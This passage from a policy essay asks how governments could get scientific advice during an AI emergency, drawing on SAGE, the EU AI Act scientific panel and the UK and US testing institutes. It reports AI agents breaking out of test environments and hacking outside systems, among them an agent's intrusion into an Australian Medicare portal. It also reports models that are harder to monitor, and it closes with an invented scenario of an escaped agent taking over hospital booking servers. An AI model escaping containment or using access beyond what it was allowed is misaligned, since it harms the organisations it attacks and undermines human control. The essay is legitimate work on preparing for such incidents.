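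2. Members draft the alert. It must give a contact for the company that provides the model, describe the facts and explain the panel's suspicion.

3. A simple majority of the members must approve it. In a panel of 60, that means at least 31 votes. The panel then sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel.

4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first. Before it takes action, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

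5. The Commission may then demand documents and information from the company, evaluate the model itself, or require the company to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert therefore requires the AI Office to decide whether to act against the company. SAGE had no equivalent power in 2020. It could advise ministers to act quickly, but no rule gave them a deadline for deciding.

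The panel may need confidential information from a company before it can judge whether an alert is justified, but it cannot demand this itself. The rapporteur for a task needs the support of at least a third of the 60 members, and must then ask the AI Office to request the information. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse in order to protect trade secrets. If it agrees and the company replies, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the material.

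This arrangement protects secrets, but it could make the vote on an alert awkward. An alert needs the approval of 31 members, and if the case depended on confidential material, at least 28 of them would have to trust colleagues who had seen the evidence. If the AI Office took all the time it is allowed for both the information request and the alert, the panel would wait four weeks, plus the company's time to answer.

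The pay rules are another weakness. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but members who draft an alert on their own initiative are not entitled to payment. The panel's most independent work may therefore be unpaid.

The panel appears not to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work mention none, although the rules do not clearly require the Commission to publish alerts. Instead, the panel has helped with an investigation that the Commission opened on its own initiative. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that help to improve AI systems, and how easily people can monitor models.

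After that meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were harder to monitor. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when it discussed its priorities.

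The incidents have raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment and attacks an outside organisation. The Act generally excludes research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market, so the answer is unclear, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. Even if the panel reasonably suspected a serious risk from such a model and issued an alert, the company could dispute the Commission's power to act on it.

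### Government institutes that test models

Evidence panels can only summarise what other people have found out. Britain and the United States also employ scientists to test models directly.

The UK Government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff examine whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, how easily users can bypass their safeguards, and whether models might evade human control. It can choose its own research and publishes many of its results. It is not a regulator and has relied on voluntary agreements for access to companies' models.

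In July 2026 the government moved responsibility for the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). In September the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute is now organisationally close to the people who would manage an emergency.

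The AI Security Institute (2026) used that access when it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Downing Street published the letter the next day. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This was a general warning about the technology, not advice on how to handle a particular incident.

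The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

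An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which left the centre dependent on the companies' cooperation.

Government staff can start work on an incident without waiting for a committee to be appointed, and they may already know the model involved. But they are testers employed by a government department, and neither institute has outside experts as members who can question its findings the way SAGE's participants questioned the modellers.

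### American boards that closed

The US Department of Homeland Security had a board of outside advisers on AI for less than nine months. It announced the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board advised the homeland security secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested what AI developers, infrastructure operators and others should each do to keep those services safe. Several of the board's members ran companies with an interest in light regulation.

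On 20 January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, saying that it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. The order also emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that examined major cyberattacks after they happened. The board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. It did not advise during emergencies, but it could have been adapted to study AI incidents and publish the lessons.

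The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The commission completed its work and closed in October 2021, a few months after issuing its final report.

### Whether anyone would advise in an AI crisis

No government appears to have set up a body of outside scientists specifically to advise it during an AI emergency. Several existing bodies could do part of the job.

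In Britain, SAGE could be the crisis advisory body for AI, because its remit covers any kind of emergency and COBR can activate it. But the government's list of past activations contains no AI incident, and the government has not announced a SAGE exercise for one, although officials may have held one in private. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the Government Office for Science published five scenarios in July 2026 for how AI might develop. Officials can use them to see whether a policy would work in different futures, which is useful for planning but does not test whether a group of experts can agree on advice in two days.

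On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that officials were still studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. They were working with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and that Britain would need new expertise and capabilities.

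The Cabinet Office also planned to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Such reports would give advisers examples to study before a serious emergency, but would not determine who advises ministers during one.

Patrick Vallance, who led SAGE through the pandemic, has chaired the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce since July and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy, encourage economic growth and help public services adopt AI. It is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought and delivered vaccines in the pandemic, rather than on SAGE.

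The United States has rehearsed its response to an AI incident, but without a scientific advisory body. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led more than 50 experts from government and industry through a simulated cyberattack involving AI. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information. The exercises helped companies and agencies coordinate, but nobody in them had SAGE's task of producing an agreed account of the evidence for political leaders.

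The EU's scientific panel came closest to giving crisis advice in October 2026, when the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents from that summer. By then, the panel was helping to investigate the incidents rather than contain them. In a future emergency, its members could meet at short notice and the AI Office could ask for their opinion. But the AI Office regulates AI models, and other parts of government would have to decide whether to close a power station or disconnect a hospital's computers.

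### Proposals for an emergency body

Most proposals for crisis bodies have come from people who think an AI emergency would cross borders. In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for dangers to the world's financial system. Through the new board, national regulators would pool their expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises and try to stop trouble in one country from spreading. A separate scientific panel would assess the evidence.

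The UN's advisory body on AI made a similar proposal in its interim report of December 2023, which included coordinating emergency responses among the tasks that international institutions should perform. But none of the new institutions it recommended in its final report, nine months later, would deal mainly with emergencies.

Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In an open letter in November 2026, three European organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to support the board. As Uuk reports, they argued that the latest models had become dangerously capable of cyberattacks, and that AI systems had attacked European computers after their developers lost control. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their own models.

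Finland and Norway have led a related initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. A monitoring body could notice a danger and warn governments, but it would need further arrangements to answer their questions during an emergency.

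The American government has opposed international regulation, fearing that it would slow innovation, and President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She adds that incidents often involve more than one country, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The American objection is stronger against a body that can impose rules than against one that only advises. Even so, an advisory body without American support might struggle to get information from OpenAI or Anthropic.

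Other proposals concern national governments. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would cope if a model escaped human control, a foreign state stole a powerful model, or someone used a public model to develop biological weapons. They argued that officials should prepare to detect and respond to such threats even though nobody can know their exact form or timing, as they already do for terrorism and pandemics.

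Joe O'Brien and colleagues (2024), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described a system in which anyone who discovered that a model had a dangerous new ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies best placed to prepare a defence, and these agencies could work with outside experts. The aim is for the government to learn of a new ability before criminals do, so that it has time to protect the likely targets.

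A company might hesitate to make such a report if it feared a lawsuit, bad publicity or the loss of its secrets, and attackers could learn what to try from a leaked report. Those who report would therefore need legal protection, and the coordinator would need strict limits on who could read the details. Those limits would make it harder to consult enough outside experts.

In Britain, the main objection to a new emergency body is that SAGE already exists. A second body might compete with it for the same few specialists and leave ministers unsure whom to ask. Under the existing guidance, the government could instead arrange a sub-group of AI experts for SAGE in advance, without a new law or an international agreement.

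## How far the pandemic lessons apply to an AI emergency

A SAGE sub-group of AI experts would inherit methods that British officials developed for epidemics, floods and volcanic ash. The usual argument for reusing them is that an AI emergency, like the pandemic, would probably move fast, produce uncertain evidence and require experts to explain it to ministers. On this argument, a body that avoids SAGE's mistakes should work for AI too.

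SAGE's difficulties offer lessons for an AI emergency only if they arose from features that both kinds of emergency share. Some did, since vague requests for advice and exhausted volunteers are likely in any fast, technical emergency. But much of SAGE's experience, good and bad, depended on features specific to an epidemic, such as hospital patient counts and a century of research on how infections spread.

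### Capabilities change in months, incidents in hours

SAGE met about once a week for two years, which roughly suited a disease that doubled every few days and data that arrived a week late. AI advisers have to follow both model capabilities, which change over months, and individual incidents, which may be over in hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how AI models' cyber abilities changed over months in its 2026 tests. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thought it would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and beat a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos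 Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and deliberately left no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. AISI published the result on 1 December. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

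The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, as Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could break into a particular bank. But AISI's April network had no active defenders either, and its security was weaker. A higher limit on tokens (the pieces of text that models process) does not explain the improvement, since the median run on Zero Energy used 73 million and AISI had allowed up to 100 million per attempt in April.

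The second full International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, before these test results. A minister who relied only on the yearly report would have to wait for the next edition to learn that models had gone from never finishing the weak network to always beating the strong one. Governments have faster sources. AISI published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, it had assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But officials may still write emergency plans from the yearly report and not revise them when a new test result comes out.

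AISI has also had to correct its estimate of the pace of change, much as SAGE did. It measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times longer at the slower rate and 5.9 times longer at the faster one.

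A doubling of AI capabilities is not equivalent to a doubling of cases in an epidemic. A more capable model does harm only if somebody misuses it or loses control of it, so nobody can use the doubling time of AI capabilities to calculate how much harm a week's delay would cause.

An AI incident could move too fast for a committee that meets weekly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the median speed, a model could complete ten such attacks in sequence between two weekly meetings of SAGE. A body for AI emergencies therefore needs a few people on call at night and prepared advice that is revised every few months.

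### Facts that companies hold

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The last date comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

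| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
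| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, so the direct harm was small. But for 83 of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach, nobody in the Australian government knew that OpenAI's agent was responsible. Even a perfectly prepared advisory body in Canberra would have had nothing to advise on during those 83 days.

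The government then took nine days to pass the news upwards. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Having a named contact at each agency and each AI company would be an easy way to address that part of the delay.

Australia has since accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see which delays the reviewers thought mattered most.

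A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. OpenAI discovered the incident only when it looked back through billions of test and training runs, so faster warning also depends on companies monitoring their agents while they run. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament in October and described new measures for dealing with rogue agents.

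Outside scientists could get evidence more easily in the pandemic, though less so at the start. In 2020 the Associated Press found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. Once the genome was public, scientists anywhere could build a test and examine the virus. Nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model, or the logs of what it did, without the company's help. The victim of an attack does have some evidence of its own. Services Australia, for example, could confirm the weakness in its server once it knew where to look.

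AI companies are also the first to learn what their models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that includes attacking well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI chose to publish that finding, but a government should not have to depend on companies choosing to disclose. Six large AI developers can already share information about threats with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An emergency body would need a similar agreement with the companies, signed in advance and covering logs as well as warnings.

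### Experts inside and outside the companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took this advice, emergency bodies would find it easier to recruit experts with recent experience of the most advanced models and no employer to protect. SAGE had no comparable supply of experts, because most of its scientists already worked in universities.

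Former AI company employees' knowledge would go out of date sooner than an epidemiologist's. Someone who left a company in January may never have worked on the model that causes an incident in December. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent former employees from describing what they saw. And if everyone who prioritizes safety leaves, fewer people inside the companies will be inclined to call the government when something goes wrong.

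Governments have their own experts. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in two years by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers may understand a model's behaviour better than most people outside the company that built it. But in an emergency, advisers would also need to know which tools a particular agent had, what instructions it received and which computers it could reach. Only the company's current staff can answer those questions quickly.

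There is a good case for letting company experts attend meetings, but only as witnesses. An engineer who built the agent may be the only person who can say whether a shutdown command reached every copy, but also has a strong reason to say that it did. The group could question the engineer, then agree its advice after the engineer has left. An expert from a rival company could help check the answers, although rivals also have commercial interests and may overlook the same problems.

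### Consensus without a settled science

Epidemiologists had been using mathematical models of epidemics since the 1920s and could compare their results with many past outbreaks. SAGE still misjudged the doubling time, but this background gave its members a common method for finding the mistake. Everyone defined the reproduction number the same way and agreed that more hospital data would improve the estimate.

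AI experts have no comparable theory of how advanced models will behave, and they disagree about basic questions. In 2024 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute described a project with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of structured discussion brought them little closer. A consensus statement from SAGE would have been useless if its experts had differed by a factor of more than 100 on how many people the virus might kill.

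But ministers in an emergency would seldom need an answer to that question. They would ask whether an agent was still running, which systems it had reached, and whether hospitals should disconnect from a supplier. People with opposite views about AI's effects by 2100 could well agree on the answers, because investigators can settle these questions with logs and tests. Cyber security has established methods for investigating a break-in, even if the intruder is an AI agent. If somebody used a model to create a dangerous virus, the government would need epidemiologists, and the lessons of the pandemic would apply almost unchanged.

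Disagreement about fundamentals would matter more once ministers asked whether an incident could happen again. Some experts might blame a badly written instruction, which the company could correct before carrying on. Others might blame a general tendency of the model, which would put every business using it at risk. The UK Government guidance already expects SAGE to report how many experts agree, where they differ and why. For AI, the most useful addition would be a test to distinguish the two explanations, with a deadline for running it.

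### AI tools for the advisers

AI may also help advisers work faster. During the pandemic, SAGE's behavioural and environmental groups could not keep up with new research. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR, an AI system for reviewing medical research, had reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews in two days, a task they estimated would have taken people about 12 years of work. In a separate comparison, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%. If SPI-B had had such a tool in April 2020, it could have searched the new polls and studies every night.

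DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions at which specialists used advanced AI models to scan the British government's public code for weaknesses. In an emergency, the same people could use models to sort logs or write simulation code.

Finding evidence is safer to automate than summarising it. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared almost 5,000 AI-written summaries of scientific papers with the originals. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to make broader claims than the research supported. Newer models may well do better, but these errors are dangerous for an advisory body because a busy minister will not notice that a qualification is missing.

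Using several models as a check gives less protection than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among five models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. The secretariat should have people check a random sample of what the models discard, as well as what they select.

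An AI emergency might involve the same models that advisers' tools depend on. Otto-SR ran on OpenAI's models, so it would be an awkward choice for investigating an incident at OpenAI. The company might have to switch the model off, or the model might have the flaw the advisers were looking for. The advisers' questions would also pass through OpenAI's computers. An emergency body should have at least two tools from different developers ready, one of them running on the government's own machines, and should rehearse working without either.

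### The case against the analogy

A sceptic could argue that the pandemic is the wrong precedent and that WannaCry is a much better one, because it was stopped before a scientific committee would have met. WannaCry was a malicious program that locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including machines at more than a third of the NHS's hospital and care organisations in England. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped it by buying an internet address, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House.

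The sceptic can also argue that a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody could switch off the coronavirus. Engineers would then do the urgent work, and ministers would have little to decide. Human attackers could also read an advisory group's minutes, as could an AI agent with internet access, but an epidemic does not change in response to what scientists publish. On this view, governments should spend their money on cyber defence, because a "SAGE for AI" would take scarce specialists away from the response and give ministers false confidence that they were prepared.

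This argument is strong for the first few hours, when engineers should be in charge. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that during WannaCry, some NHS organisations shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough. The engineer fixing the software cannot decide alone whether a hospital should disconnect, because the decision affects patients as well as computers.

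Switching off the AI model may not end the emergency, because attackers may have copied it or its developer may have released it for anyone to download. In either case, no company controls every copy. Even when a shutdown works, the government has to decide whether other organisations can safely use similar models. SAGE exists to advise on decisions like this, which may take weeks and affect several departments.

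Wilkinson and colleagues compared WannaCry with COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, and concluded that responses work best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. The paper covers only three cases and is mainly about international rules for AI, not scientific advice. But its conclusion is consistent with the pandemic record on staff, contacts and procedures. It does not support copying SAGE's weekly meetings or its assumption that the data will arrive through public services.

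### An invented incident, hour by hour

In this fictional scenario, Britain has set up an AI sub-group of SAGE with 12 security-cleared experts, two of whom are always on call. Its secretariat has a contact at each large AI company, and the companies have agreed to call within an hour of discovering that an agent has escaped from a test. Officials have also prepared a list of emergency measures with rough costs.

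At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, a developer asks an AI agent to make a computing job cheaper in an internal test. The agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into a firm that supplies booking software to 40 hospitals, to use the firm's servers. By 7:30 it has full control of them. The advisory group can do nothing during these hours because it does not know anything has happened.

At 9 a.m., booking screens freeze in several hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre starts investigating what looks like an ordinary criminal attack. At 11, the developer notices unusual activity, stops the agent and phones the secretariat. That call may save the investigators days of searching for a human attacker.

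The Chief Scientific Adviser calls a precautionary meeting without waiting for COBR. Several departments could plausibly take charge, since the incident involves hospitals, computer security and AI. Under existing guidance, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which should lead, and the scientists can start before there is a lead department.

At 2 p.m. seven of the experts meet by video. An engineer from the developer answers their questions and leaves. The urgent question is whether other copies of the agent are still running with stolen passwords. Before discussing it, each expert privately sends the secretariat a probability, and the estimates range from 8% to 50%.

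Officials estimate that if other copies are running and nobody acts, the harm will cost £25 million. Disconnecting all 40 hospitals from the software would cost £4 million and prevent all of the harm. Changing every administrator's password would cost £1 million and prevent 80% of the harm. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, including any harm it fails to prevent.

| Chance that other copies are running | Do nothing | Change passwords | Disconnect the hospitals |
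|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | £2.0 million | £1.4 million | £4 million |
| 20% | £5.0 million | £2.0 million | £4 million |
| 50% | £12.5 million | £3.5 million | £4 million |

Changing the passwords is the cheapest choice at any probability between 5% and 60%, so all the experts' estimates support it even though they differ by a factor of six. At 4 p.m. the group sends ministers the range, the table and a note that the developer's logs would narrow the estimate.

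Ministers still have to judge how serious the harm to patients would be. If they consider it twice as serious as officials assumed, disconnecting the hospitals becomes the better choice whenever the probability is above 30%. The experts' disagreement would then matter, and ministers would have to decide how cautious to be. COBR meets at 5 p.m. and chooses to change the passwords. Without the prepared list, officials would have spent the afternoon working out the options.

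### The following weeks

In the first week, the developer hands over several million lines of logs. The secretariat uses another company's model to sort them, and analysts check the results by hand. They find two suspicious connections to a foreign cloud company. The group asks the cloud company for its records but has no power to demand them, and the company takes six days to reply. The password change has given the group some time, but it still cannot tell ministers whether the incident is over.

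In the second week, AISI's testers run the agent 20 times in a sealed environment, and it tries to escape three times. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Some of the experts blame the wording of the developer's instruction, and others the underlying model. Banks and councils use the same model, and ministers want to know whether to ask them to stop. The group reports both explanations and asks for more runs with the instruction rewritten. It also tells ministers it has not estimated what a pause would cost the economy, so the Treasury knows nobody else is doing that work.

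By the fourth week the testers have run the agent 100 times with the original instruction, and it has tried to escape in six of those runs. The plausible range for the rate of escape attempts is now 2% to 13%. In another 100 runs with the rewritten instruction, it never tries. This makes the instruction the more likely cause, although the rate with the rewritten instruction could still be up to about 4%. The group advises that users can keep the model if they restrict what it can reach on the internet. It publishes its evidence without the details of the break-in, and records that two members would have preferred a pause.

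All of this depends on the developer's call on the first morning. If the developer had instead found the escape in a retrospective review, as OpenAI did in Australia, the call might have come 54 or more days later. In the meantime, the hospitals would have restored their booking screens and blamed criminals, any remaining copies of the agent would have had time to use the stolen passwords, and nobody would have called the 12 experts.
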